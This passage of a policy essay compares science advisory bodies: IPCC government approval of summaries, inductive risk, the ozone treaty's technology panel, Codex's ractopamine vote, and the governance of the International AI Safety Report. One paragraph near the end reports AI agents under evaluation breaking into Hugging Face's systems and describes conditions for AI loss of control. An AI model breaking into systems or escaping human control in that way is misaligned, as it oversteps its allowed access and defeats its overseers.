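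Mach and colleagues also looked at passages that were politically sensitive, and most of these grew.

| Passage | Words in draft | Words approved |
|---|---|---|
| Observed temperature rise (science, 2013) | 132 | 217 |
| Apparent slowdown in warming (science, 2013) | 54 | 128 |
| Cumulative emissions (science, 2013) | 145 | 275 |
| Global economic impacts (impacts, 2014) | 113 | 259 |
| Box on "dangerous" climate change (impacts, 2014) | 445 | 593 |
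| International cooperation (mitigation, 2014) | 677 | 233 |
| Box on "dangerous" climate change (synthesis, 2014) | 156 | 0 |

Delegates approved a longer box on dangerous climate change at one session and deleted a box on the same subject at another that year, so the subject alone did not decide the outcome. Mach and colleagues point to the mood of a session and how its chairs run it. The 2007 summary on impacts and the 2014 summary on mitigation had the most deletions relative to additions, and both came from unusually bitter meetings, although heavy rewriting beforehand may have caused some of the bitterness.

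The study has limits. Chris Field, one of its four authors, had co-chaired the group whose summary they classified, and the team relied on its own knowledge of why each change was made. Field called approval "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, so he was hardly a detached observer. The comparison also omits anything authors left out before governments saw a draft, and a word count doesn't distinguish useful explanations from caveats that weaken the point. The 2022 summary on mitigation grew from 31 pages to 53, and Hughes suspects that some governments wanted it to be too long to circulate widely. Still, the numbers make it hard to argue that governments mainly cut text. They usually add it, and they cut where the text bears on a current negotiation.

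### The Berlin deletions of 2014

The clearest case of such cutting came in Berlin in April 2014, when governments met to approve the fifth assessment's summary on mitigation. The draft contained figures showing the emissions of countries grouped by region or income.

The grouping mattered because it differed from the treaty's. An annex to the UNFCCC lists the countries that counted as industrialised in 1992, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission targets only for them. In 2014 states were negotiating what became the 2015 Paris Agreement, and whether to keep this division was among their hardest disputes. Sorting countries by income put China and Brazil in an "upper-middle" category that did not exist in the treaty, and suggested another way to share the effort of cutting emissions.

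Governments had revealed their positions in written comments on the draft. One comment from the developed countries' side was that the summary left out the part Asian coal had played in rising emissions. Another was that developing countries had produced 48 per cent of all greenhouse gas emissions between 1850 and 2010. China replied, in effect, that the draft dwelt on the years from 2000 to 2010 and neglected historical emissions per person. These claims could all be accurate, but different countries look responsible depending on the period chosen and on whether emissions are counted as a total or an average.

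A contact group worked on the problem over three days without solving it. Delegates then removed the disputed figures and all the related paragraphs. Mach and colleagues count three whole figures and ten panels removed, while Hughes counts four figures. The countries that opposed the income categories said openly that they feared negotiators would use the summary in the talks on the new agreement. Their fear was reasonable, because in 2007 a table from a chapter of the fourth assessment, on how rich and poor countries might share emission cuts, had appeared in the treaty talks in Bali within months.

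In the same week, governments cut two-thirds of the words in the section on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had led the work on it, wrote to the working group's three co-chairs expressing his "disappointment and frustration", and published the letter as *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?*. He said delegates in small closed meetings had suppressed text that might embarrass them in the negotiations. A week later, in Resources' *Understanding the IPCC*, he stressed that governments had not questioned the scientific validity of the deleted text. The co-chairs replied in the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2* (2014) that his questions were "relevant and important".

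Other authors published the deleted figures in *Science*, where one main idea was that the document had become a summary by policymakers instead of for them. They disagreed about the remedy. David Victor and two colleagues wanted more attention for the panel's technical summaries, which governments do not edit line by line. Victor later suggested handling the most political questions in a separate process outside governments' control. Navroz Dubash and two colleagues opposed further insulation from governments. They thought authors should learn to anticipate how governments would read a figure and work with them on presenting it.

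There is a case for both proposals. Nobody disputed the emissions data, which supports Victor, but no way of grouping countries was neutral while states were arguing about how to group them, which supports Dubash. The deleted analysis remained in the chapters, where anyone could read it, but it no longer had every government's approval, so a negotiator who cited it could not say that the other side had already agreed to it.

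### Caution, and what governments get in return

A different complaint is that the whole procedure makes the IPCC understate the danger. *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), by Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues, argued this using the fourth assessment's projections of sea-level rise. The assessment projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. It noted that this range left out faster flow from the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica, because its scientists did not think existing models could estimate it. A reader who took the upper figure as a worst case would have been misled. *The Limits of Consensus* argued that governments now needed "a full exploration of uncertainty" more than consensus, since someone planning a sea wall has to know about the unlikely but ruinous outcomes.

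In 2013, Keynyn Brysse and colleagues extended the criticism to a range of the panel's projections and concluded that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They attributed this more to the norms of science, which reward restraint and make scientists wary of seeming emotional, than to political pressure. *A simple climate change model for the concerned public*, published in 2026, repeats the argument and adds that underestimates harm a scientist's reputation less than overestimates do.

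The sea-level case is good evidence that consensus can hide a risk, but not good evidence against government approval, because the chapter's own authors made the omission. An expert panel with no governments in it could easily do the same. The IPCC has also erred in the other direction. A notorious error in its fourth assessment greatly exaggerated how fast Himalayan glaciers were melting, and it appeared in a chapter that governments had not examined line by line.

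Approval probably adds some caution of its own. A government that wants a weaker sentence can keep objecting, but one that wants a stronger sentence needs the authors' support and everyone else's consent. Critics have suggested that experts should vote or publish minority reports, which would at least make disagreement visible. Proposals for an AI panel have included similar ideas. The IPCC's procedures already allow minority reports on the summaries, though hardly anyone has used them.

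The main defence of approval is that it commits governments to the findings. Rajendra Pachauri, then the panel's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that all governments had approved the latest report and so had "full ownership of its contents". *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025) observes that delegates to the UNFCCC, which also works by consensus, do not usually question an approved summary. This saves the negotiators from arguing about the physics again. Campaigners also cite the summaries in court as facts that the defendant government has accepted.

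Governments commit to fairly little when they approve a summary. When they approved the 1.5 °C report in 2018, the United States put a statement on the record that approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. Approval makes it awkward for a government to deny a finding, but does not make the government act on it or even agree that it matters. That is still more than an unapproved expert report can achieve, which helps explain why authors put up with a week of line-by-line approval.

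### Can a summary be neutral?

The IPCC promises to prescribe no policy and to be neutral, though its principles add that authors may have to deal objectively with factors "relevant to the application of particular policies". Its procedures define the summary as policy-relevant but policy-neutral, and the panel repeats the phrase in its publicity.

The "burning embers" diagram shows how hard it is to keep both promises and be useful. The authors meant to judge how severe the harms were at each temperature and leave governments to decide how much was too much. They blurred the colours of the bars so that no sharp line would seem to mark the start of danger. This did not prevent the complaints about the third and fourth assessments. For the fifth, the authors drafted a version that engaged much more closely with 1.5 °C and 2 °C, the limits that states were discussing. At the approval session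 Britain, supported by Slovenia, proposed removing all the dotted lines from the figure "so as to appear scientifically neutral".

A line at 2 °C would have helped delegates find the number they were arguing about, and including it would not have been a recommendation to stay below it. The British objection about appearances had some force, because a line in an official diagram makes a political target look like a scientific one. The episode shows that trying to make a diagram look neutral can make it less useful to governments.

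The philosophers Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown have argued that the claim to neutrality is seriously misleading and has harmed the panel. People who expect an assessment to have no bearing on what governments should do will see any finding that helps one side as a broken promise. They think "neutral" can be defined in a defensible way that fits what the panel does, but that future advisory bodies should choose their words more carefully. A finding that emissions cause dangerous warming favours policies to cut emissions, for anyone who wants to avoid the danger, and it would be odd to want a report with no such implications.

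Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the co-chairs Stavins addressed his letter to, developed an alternative with the philosopher Martin Kowarsch. In their account, assessors act as map-makers, setting out several routes to a goal, with the costs, side effects and value judgements each involves, and leaving the choice to governments. One route to 2 °C might depend on nuclear power, another on energy crops and a third on using less energy. If it turned out that the crops would take up farmland and raise food prices, governments might choose a different route or reconsider the goal. Edenhofer and Kowarsch ask assessors to show what follows from different people's values, rather than to have no values themselves.

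Silke Beck and Jeroen Oomen replied in 2021 that the map-maker had turned out to be a "corridor-maker". Their chief example was a technology that grows plants, burns them for energy and buries the carbon dioxide. Nobody had shown that it could work on the scale required, but many scenarios in the fifth assessment relied on it because it was a cheap way to meet the target in the economic models. Although no author recommended it, it has appeared in more and more national plans since 2015, while options that the models were not built to include, such as an economy that does not grow, have received little attention. *Blurred boundaries at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* similarly objects that policymakers cannot find out exactly which policy assumptions produced each scenario in the sixth assessment.

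This criticism is strong, but it applies partly to the published research rather than to the IPCC. The IPCC assesses existing studies, so it cannot describe a route that nobody has explored. It can say which routes are missing, and governments can ask for them, as they did when their request for the 1.5 °C report prompted a wave of new modelling. An assessment that identifies these gaps would still steer its readers, but less than one that looks complete.

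### Inductive risk

The disputes over caution and neutrality both raise the question of how much evidence an assessor needs before stating that a danger exists. Philosophers call the chance of getting this wrong inductive risk. Richard Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) argues that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is good enough. How good it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

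Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real, F the harm from a false alarm, where a panel asserts the danger and is wrong, and M the harm from a missed danger, where the panel says nothing and the danger is real. Assume that being right does no harm.

- The expected cost of asserting the danger is (1 − *p*) × F.
- The expected cost of saying nothing is *p* × M.

Asserting it is the better choice when *p* × M is larger than (1 − *p*) × F, or equivalently when *p* is larger than F/(F + M). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. If missing the danger is nine times as bad, so that M = 9F, the threshold falls to 10 per cent.

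The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer from a panel's threshold how it weighs false alarms against missed dangers. In the IPCC's vocabulary, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90 per cent. A panel that mentioned only dangers that were very likely would be acting as if a false alarm were nine times as bad as a missed danger. Few people responsible for a low-lying city would agree. The habits that Brysse and colleagues described may feel like scientific rigour to the scientists themselves, but they imply a view about which mistakes are worse.

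Heather Douglas showed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that the problem begins long before anyone writes a conclusion. One of her cases was dioxin, a pollutant that the EPA later reassessed. In 1978 researchers published a study of rats fed dioxin, and over the next 12 years two other groups of pathologists re-examined the same liver slides. The three groups counted different numbers of tumours. Some slides were borderline, and a pathologist who calls the doubtful ones harmless will raise fewer false alarms but miss more cancers. Douglas argued that values may help scientists decide how much evidence is enough, but must never count as evidence.

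Richard Jeffrey answered Rudner in 1956 by denying that scientists need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let whoever has to act decide how probable is enough. A port authority, a farmer and an insurer may all use the same finding about sea level, but a mistake would have different consequences for each, so no single threshold chosen by the scientist could suit them all. Gregor Betz extended the reply in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) to cases where nobody can give a reliable probability. Scientists can then hedge their claims, by giving a wide range or by saying only that they cannot rule something out, until the claims are beyond reasonable doubt.

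IPCC authors first judge how much evidence there is and how well it agrees, and express the result as a level of confidence, from very low to very high. If they can quantify a finding, they add a likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". Each government can then set its own threshold for acting on a finding. Governments also use the system tactically. In 2021, Saudi Arabia repeatedly asked for sentences without a confidence or likelihood term to be clarified or cut, and Germany replied that statements of fact did not need one.

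Rudner had foreseen Jeffrey's reply. A scientist who states that a probability is 90 per cent is accepting a claim about that probability, again on incomplete evidence. Hedging the claim helps, but the calculation already includes the doubtful slides. In *Inductive Risk, Deferred Decisions, and Climate Science Advising* (2017), Havstad and Brown applied the point to the map-makers. Assessors and the researchers they rely on make so many of these choices, over so many years, that they cannot refer each one to governments.

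Assessors can attach a probability to everything they put in a short summary, but they also have to choose what to include. Guidance written for the fifth assessment suggested that key findings should generally have robust evidence and fairly high confidence. An unlikely catastrophe with thin evidence may therefore be described carefully in a chapter but left out of the 30 pages that ministers read. Assessors should follow Jeffrey's and Betz's advice, which reduces this problem, but choosing what to include still imposes a threshold, however carefully they hedge the findings.

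Governments can at least set that threshold openly and in advance. Under the same guidance, after the argument over the ice sheets, authors were to report the improbable extremes of a distribution wherever they matter for decisions. This rule resembles the written guidelines that the American committee of 1983 wanted for choosing among dose curves. If governments agree on such a rule before they know the results, they make the value judgement that belongs to them, and no delegation can adjust the threshold later to remove a finding it dislikes.

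## Ozone and food safety: scientific panels closer to the rule-makers

Under the treaty that protects the ozone layer, governments have agreed rules of this kind in advance, so the experts who apply them can recommend a specific decision without choosing the policy behind it. The international food standards system works similarly. In both fields, the experts take questions directly from the rule-makers, which IPCC authors seldom do. But governments cannot veto what the experts write, through line-by-line approval or any other means.

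### Assessment as a treaty duty

States adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to cut the production and use of chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, where it blocks ultraviolet radiation. Article 6 requires the parties to assess their control measures at least every four years, starting in 1990, on the basis of "available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information". They must convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment, and the panels then have a year to report. Because the treaty sets this timetable, a government would have to circumvent the treaty to delay the evidence until after the decision, as some governments seem to want to do in the IPCC's timetable dispute.

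Three panels carry out the assessments. Hundreds of scientists contribute to the Scientific Assessment Panel, which reports on the state of the ozone layer. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel covers the damage that extra ultraviolet radiation does to people, crops and ecosystems. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) examines whether substitutes work, what they cost and who still needs the old chemicals. The first panels gave governments concrete figures. An early working paper from the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, includes an estimate that losing 1 per cent of the ozone may raise cases of non-melanoma skin cancer by 3 per cent.

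At first, under the original terms of reference published by the Ozone Secretariat, the parties drafted the recommendations themselves, through a working group of governments that also merged the experts' reports.

New evidence can change the rules fairly quickly. Parties can use an "adjustment", which takes effect without ratification, to tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers. Only adding a new chemical requires an amendment that states must ratify. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) recounts that in London in 1990, the year of the first assessment, parties tightened the existing limits and added ten more chlorofluorocarbons and two other chemicals, then tightened the limits again in 1992. Industry was also developing substitutes, so this doesn't prove that the panels caused the changes, but the drafters of Article 6 had scheduled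 the assessments so that parties would have the evidence when they could act on it.

### The technology panel and its industry experts

TEAP has around 20 members and five specialist committees of about 20 people each, on subjects such as refrigeration, fire suppression and the pesticide methyl bromide. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*, governments nominate the panel's members and the annual Meeting of the Parties appoints them for up to four years. About half the members should come from developing countries. Current government representatives cannot serve, and members may not take instructions from governments, companies or campaign groups.

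Governments choose the members but do not control the text. The experts write by consensus and must reflect minority views. They meet without observers and keep their drafts confidential. Governments can ask for further analysis of a finished report but cannot rewrite it. TEAP's terms of reference state that it "does not evaluate policy issues and does not recommend policy", though it gives technical recommendations when the parties ask for them.

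Critics of seating industry experts on the panel fear that they will defend their employers' chemicals or promote their employers' substitutes. An engineer at a refrigerant manufacturer, for example, has a stake in whether the panel finds a rival product feasible. Supporters reply that these experts have knowledge the panel needs. An atmospheric chemist can explain why a coolant is harmful, but an engineer who builds air conditioners is better placed to judge whether the alternative will work in extreme heat, such as a Kuwaiti summer.

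The parties have accepted the risk and tried to manage it. Under their rules, the panel should balance its members' different affiliations as far as possible. Members declare their jobs, shares, patents and funding every year. Anyone who withholds information, for instance to protect a commercial secret, must stay out of discussions on related topics. Three-quarters of the panel can exclude a colleague from a particular piece of work.

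These rules deal better with individuals' interests than with assumptions shared by a whole industry. The meetings are also closed, so outsiders have little chance to see how an industry member argued. But a panel without industry members would have to get its information on costs and performance from the same companies, and would have no member able to challenge it.

### An exemption for strawberry plants

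Methyl bromide is a gas that growers use to kill pests in soil. The parties have phased out most uses but can grant exemptions for "critical" ones. A government that wants an exemption must show both that going without the gas would significantly disrupt a market and that growers have no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment.

The procedure takes most of a year. Governments apply by 24 January, and TEAP's methyl bromide committee normally publishes its first recommendations in May. The parties discuss them in June or July, and applicants can respond. The committee then issues final recommendations before the parties decide at their annual meeting.

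In 2024 Canada sought an exemption to use methyl bromide on strawberry runners, the shoots from which nurseries raise new plants. After TEAP reported in August, the parties allowed Canada 2.85 tonnes for 2025, minus any stocks it already had. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8* notes that Canada had committed not to apply for 2026, and states that "all parties should strive to respect the results" of the panel's work. This was an easy case because very little methyl bromide was at stake by then.

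The experts can recommend an exemption without recommending policy because the parties made the main policy choice when they wrote the criteria. The criteria do much the same job as the written guidelines that the American committee of 1983 wanted. The experts still have to judge how expensive a substitute can be before it stops being "economically feasible".

### An estimate the parties did not match

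The treaty also has a Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries pay for the switch to other chemicals. Every three years the parties ask TEAP how much the fund will need and then decide how much to provide.

Governments negotiated what the experts would study before the work began. At a meeting in Nairobi in November 2025, they debated whether the study for 2027–2029 should cover digital tools for servicing equipment. TEAP warned them not to expect cost estimates for something so complex without enough information. They agreed to ask TEAP to "take into account" such tools. One delegation wanted to add scenarios for countries that move directly to chemicals outside the treaty's controls, but the others did not agree. Kuwait cautioned against conflicts of interest and bias in the task force that would do the study.

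The Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion* (2026) gives TEAP's first estimate as between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion. The range reflects a policy choice as well as uncertainty. The lower figures apply if the fund pays gradually for cuts in hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a group of refrigerants that warm the climate, and the higher ones if it pays for more of the cuts early. TEAP calculated the cost of each approach and left the choice to the parties. Governments discussed the estimate in Bangkok in July and asked for more analysis. By the time they met in Kigali in November, the range had moved to between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

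The parties approved $695 million, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). That is a little over half of the panel's lowest estimate, and well below the nearly $1 billion agreed three years earlier. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the parties can count money left over from earlier periods towards a budget.

Even so, the governments that wanted to pay less did not need to lower the estimate. IPCC delegates fight over a summary partly because it will come up in a separate negotiation as a text they approved. The ozone parties set the budget themselves, so they can leave the experts' estimate unchanged and agree to pay less. This protected the estimate but limited its influence over the budget, and developing countries can now point to the gap between the two.

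### Codex and the committee that advises it

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and World Health Organization (WHO) run the Codex Alimentarius Commission, in which governments adopt international food standards. The Commission's *Procedural Manual* (2014) gives the programme two aims that can conflict: protecting consumers' health and ensuring fair practices in the food trade.

A separate group of experts, the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), assesses the risks of additives and veterinary drug residues. Codex's working principles, published by FAO, require a "functional separation" between assessing risks and managing them, to protect the integrity of the science, avoid confusion about who does what and reduce conflicts of interest. This separates the two tasks further than the Red Book had advised, though the principles also describe interaction between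 assessors and managers as "essential".

The ozone and food panels differ mainly in who picks the experts.

| Point of separation | Ozone: TEAP | Food safety: JECFA |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | The parties set them by formal decision | Codex committees send a priority list |
| Experts | Governments nominate and appoint | FAO and WHO convene |
| Text | The panel decides by consensus | The committee decides |
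| Recommendations | Technical ones, on request | Limits on residues |
| Money | Members volunteer, and donors help | FAO and WHO provide most of it |
| Calendar | Yearly meetings and four-year reviews | Requests from Codex |

JECFA's recommendations do not bind Codex. For additives, for example, FAO's *Draft Risk Analysis Principles* allow governments to consider both the risk assessment and "other legitimate factors" relevant to consumers' health and fair trade. When Codex considered the drug ractopamine, the central issue became how much such factors should count.

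### The ractopamine vote

Farmers feed ractopamine to pigs and cattle to add muscle and reduce fat, not to treat disease. In 2004 JECFA reviewed the drug's toxicology, including studies in humans, and concluded that a person could safely consume up to 1 microgram per kilogram of body weight every day, or 60 micrograms for a 60-kilogram adult.

The committee then recommended limits on residues in meat of 10 micrograms per kilogram in muscle, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney. Counting the drug but not its breakdown products, the same adult would have to eat 6 kilograms of muscle meat at the limit every day to reach the safe maximum. JECFA confirmed its conclusion in 2006. In 2010 it examined new Chinese studies of pigs and estimated that a diet including liver and kidney would bring someone to about half the maximum.

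The objectors did raise scientific points. A record of the 2011 Codex session, reprinted by the University of Reading, shows that China worried about residues in lungs, which earlier studies had not measured. JECFA's secretariat replied that people who eat lung generally eat it in place of other meat, so even higher residues in lung did not suggest a danger. The EU relied on its own food safety authority, which had found too little data to propose any limit. The secretariat answered that the authority had reviewed JECFA's published evaluation without examining the original data.

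The science was therefore settled within Codex, but some members' own advisers still disagreed. The disagreement was partly about inductive risk, because the European experts wanted more evidence before treating the drug as safe. Codex's principles advise against setting a standard when there is evidence of a risk but the data are incomplete, so the EU's reading of the evidence implied that Codex should set no limit. The US regulator, by contrast, allowed 30 micrograms per kilogram in beef and 50 in pork, several times the limit Codex was considering, according to Food Safety News' *Codex votes 69-67 to advance ractopamine limits for beef and pork*.

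Other objections had little to do with residues. Many countries did not allow farmers to give animals drugs purely to make them grow, and their delegates thought Codex should take consumers' concerns into account. Since 1996, the EU had banned growth promoters and meat from animals treated with them. People who think healthy pigs should not receive drugs can still object even if the residues are safe.

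Trade made governments less willing to compromise. Countries don't have to adopt Codex standards, but since 1995 national measures that follow them have been presumed legal under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. An agreed limit would make it easier for the United States and other exporters to challenge countries that accepted no residues. Supporters of the limits warned that rejecting them would undermine JECFA. China replied that it and the EU produced 70 per cent of the world's pork, and that a standard neither of them supported would damage Codex.

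The limits had reached the last stage of the Codex procedure in 2010 and stalled there. An informal group of 11 members failed to find a compromise. Codex rules allow a vote only after every effort to reach consensus, and in 2011 delegates could not agree on whether they had made every effort. *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance* (Alemanno and Capodieci, 2012) gives the vote counts for that session, and USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) gives those for the next.

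| Session | Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Use a secret ballot? | 64 | 54 |
| 2011 | Vote on the limits at this session? | 59 | 68 |
| 2012 | Use secret ballots? | 92 | 41 |
| 2012 | Vote on the limits at this session? | 68 | 64 |
| 2012 | Adopt the limits? | 69 | 67 |

Seven members abstained in the final vote, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012). If one supporter had changed sides, the vote would have been tied. The EU votes as a bloc and cast 27 votes in 2011. If it cast the same number in 2012, it supplied two-fifths of the votes against. China, India and Russia were also opposed, according to the Council of the EU's *Ractopamine* (2012).

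The US agriculture secretary, Tom Vilsack, said in USDA's *Statement from Agriculture Secretary Vilsack* (2012) that the result affirmed "the pre-eminent role of science". The European Commission's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012) repeated that the EU had outstanding safety concerns and saw no justification for an international standard. Three assessments over six years had changed neither side's position, but they had given supporters a text to vote for. The text passed by a narrow majority, which gave it the same standing in trade law as a unanimous vote would have. Within six weeks Taiwan announced plans to allow residues in imported beef, though the timing alone doesn't show that the vote was the reason.

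In *The Ractopamine Dispute in the Codex Alimentarius Commission*, Burkard (2012) blames the link to the WTO for turning Codex from a club of food safety officials into a place where governments fight trade disputes by majority vote. He thinks Codex may lose its legitimacy as a result. Even the American delegates, who had won the vote, said that voting should be a rare exception.

Such votes are rare. At the same 2012 session, delegates adopted more than 270 limits for pesticides and over 150 provisions on food additives, nearly all without dispute. Separate assessment works well when governments disagree only about how much of a substance is safe, but helps much less when they disagree about whether anyone should use it. For example, limits for a hormone that raises cows' milk yield had been pending since 1995. The objections concerned animal welfare and antibiotic resistance, which the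 United States considered outside Codex's mandate.

To stop such disputes earlier, the EU and other governments opposed sending another growth promoter, zilpaterol, to JECFA in 2012. They argued that an assessment would waste money because the EU would block consensus on any limit. The United States objected to judging a drug before experts had studied it. A lawyer for FAO pointed out that Codex had always sent JECFA the drugs that met its criteria, and the commission put zilpaterol on the list for assessment.

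The assessment went ahead, and in November 2023 Codex adopted limits for the drug by 88 votes to 49, with 11 abstentions, according to Food Safety News' *Codex adopts standards on E coli remote audits and growth promoter* (2023). The margin was wider than for ractopamine, but more than a third of the votes cast were against. The earlier attempt to keep the drug off JECFA's list was a more serious threat to the science than this opposition, because it would have prevented the committee from assessing the drug at all.

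### How AI differs

Some proposals for an AI panel take the ozone panels as a model, but the experts there had advantages that an AI panel would lack. Ozone and food safety panels answer narrow questions. TEAP can find out whether Canadian nurseries have a substitute for one gas, and JECFA can estimate how much of one drug people eat. The UN's AI panel has to report every year on the risks, opportunities and impacts of AI in general, according to *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025). Governments could give it smaller questions, such as whether a particular safeguard stops novices from getting dangerous help with biology, but they would first need a decision that depended on the answer.

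Ozone and food experts can also measure what they assess. Laboratories in China and the United States can test the same piece of pork for ractopamine and compare results in micrograms. Scientists can check governments' reports against measurements of the atmosphere. HFC-23 is a potent greenhouse gas that factories release when they make a common refrigerant. In 2025 the scientific and technology panels told the parties that atmospheric evidence pointed to 9.6 to 13.3 thousand tonnes more emissions than reports and estimates from industry could explain. The panels could not say where the extra gas came from, and some delegates were tired of asking for updates.

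AI researchers have no comparable unit for a model's ability to cause harm. Results depend on the test, how skilfully the testers prompt the model and what tools it can use. A company may also replace an AI model between a panel's first draft and its final report, whereas a chemical such as methyl bromide stays the same. Velasco and colleagues argue that assessing AI requires faster reporting and a wider mix of expertise than traditional panels have developed.

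Codex and the Montreal Protocol's parties already had the power to adopt rules when their experts reported. Velasco and colleagues describe an older panel with looser ties to rule-makers, the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation. Since 1955 it has assessed the effects of radiation and left standards to others, including the International Atomic Energy Agency. Regulators still use its findings to write safety standards. States have not yet created a worldwide body with a comparable job for AI.

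## The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023 the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where thirty countries agreed to develop an independent report on the capabilities and risks of the most advanced AI. No treaty body or standards commission was due to act on the results. As host, the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the work. Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist who had shared the Turing Award for his research on neural networks.

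In February 2024 the UK government announced rules for the Safety Report, which it said were inspired by the practice of the IPCC and similar bodies. The rules let governments advise on the text but leave out the IPCC's most contested procedure, government approval.

### Five publications in 21 months

| Edition | Date | Occasion or subject |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | Summit in Seoul |
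| First full report | 29 January 2025 | Summit in Paris, February 2025 |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | New capabilities and what they imply for risk |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | Safeguards and risk management |
| Second full report | 3 February 2026 | Summit in India, later that month |

The interim report appeared six months after the Bletchley summit. Publishing it that quickly would have been very hard if 30 governments had needed to agree on every sentence. Both full reports came out within weeks of a summit, so in practice the host governments determine when the reports are published.

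Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, justified the first Key Update by arguing that the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report". Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl are also the lead writers of the second full report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It draws on evidence published before December 2025 and came out about two months after that cutoff.

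The International AI Safety Report concluded in February 2026 that AI systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control with no clear way for people to regain it. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bengio, by then also a co-chair of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, said in the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that the three conditions researchers had warned about had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The two judgements don't strictly conflict, because people did stop the agents. But a minister relying on the February report would have been out of date by September.

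### Who decides what goes in

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out rules that give the Chair the final decision on the report's scope and content, down to the wording. He appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers, who should come from a range of backgrounds. A secretariat advises him on these appointments but cannot overrule him.

Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. Each country invited to Bletchley can nominate one member, and so can the UN, the EU and the OECD. The panel meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. The Chair and the secretariat try to build consensus among members, and if they fail, the Chair decides. Members then see a near-final version, and any who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

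Footnotes work differently in the IPCC, where a summary needs every government's consent. Saudi Arabia gave way in 1995 because it did not want to be the only country named in a footnote. Bengio does not need anyone's consent, so a footnote in the Safety Report only lets a member who has lost an argument publicly record their disagreement. It should be easier to use, but it gives neither side much leverage.

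Many members of the report's advisory panel are not independent scientists. The members listed in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice of July 2025 include France's national coordinator for AI, a professor from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the chief technology officer of Sony. The ozone treaty's technology panel, whose members control their own text, excludes current government representatives. The Safety Report can include officials at less risk because its panel members only advise.

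The British state has a larger role than the drafting rules suggest. The secretariat sits in the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), a government body that tests advanced models. For the 2026 edition, the institute supplied nine named staff, and Mila, the Quebec research institute where Bengio is scientific adviser, supplied five. These staff help to recruit writers, collate the panel's comments, coordinate the resulting edits and advise the Chair on making the text suitable for policymakers. The Crown owns the copyright. The rules do not cover funding or how to appoint or remove a chair.

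No government or company had a veto over the first full report, but government nominees and companies commented on drafts, and civil servants coordinated edits. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* page therefore overstates the report's independence when it says there was "no industry or government influence over the content". On the same page, the UK commits to providing the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term home. Until then, a British government that lost interest could stop the work by withdrawing its staff, even if it never interfered with the content.

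The 2024 rules formally covered only the first report and called for a review before any others. By July 2025, when planning for the second report was well advanced, the rules page of the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) showed only one change since publication, to the list of panel members.

In 2026 the Chair used his power over scope to narrow the report. The first report had covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The second left these out to concentrate on "emerging risks", those arising from the most capable systems. Bengio's reasons were that uncertainty is greatest there and that the UN Panel would cover broader ground. The change brought the report and the Panel close to the "two-track" division of labour that some researchers had proposed.

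The narrower scope makes the Safety Report more useful to a government worried about biological weapons or cyberattacks, and less useful to one worried about who benefits from AI. The report takes no policy positions, but the 2026 edition opens with forewords by Bengio, a British minister and an Indian minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, whose foreword does take them. Vaishnaw wrote that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion, and that fair access to computing power and data is essential.

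### The missing country

The July 2025 panel list covered 30 countries, although Australia and the Philippines had not yet named anyone. The American nominee was Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the Department of Commerce. In November 2025, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) still put the number of countries at 30. The February 2026 report lists 29, including China, India and Saudi Arabia, and the United States is the only country missing from the earlier list.

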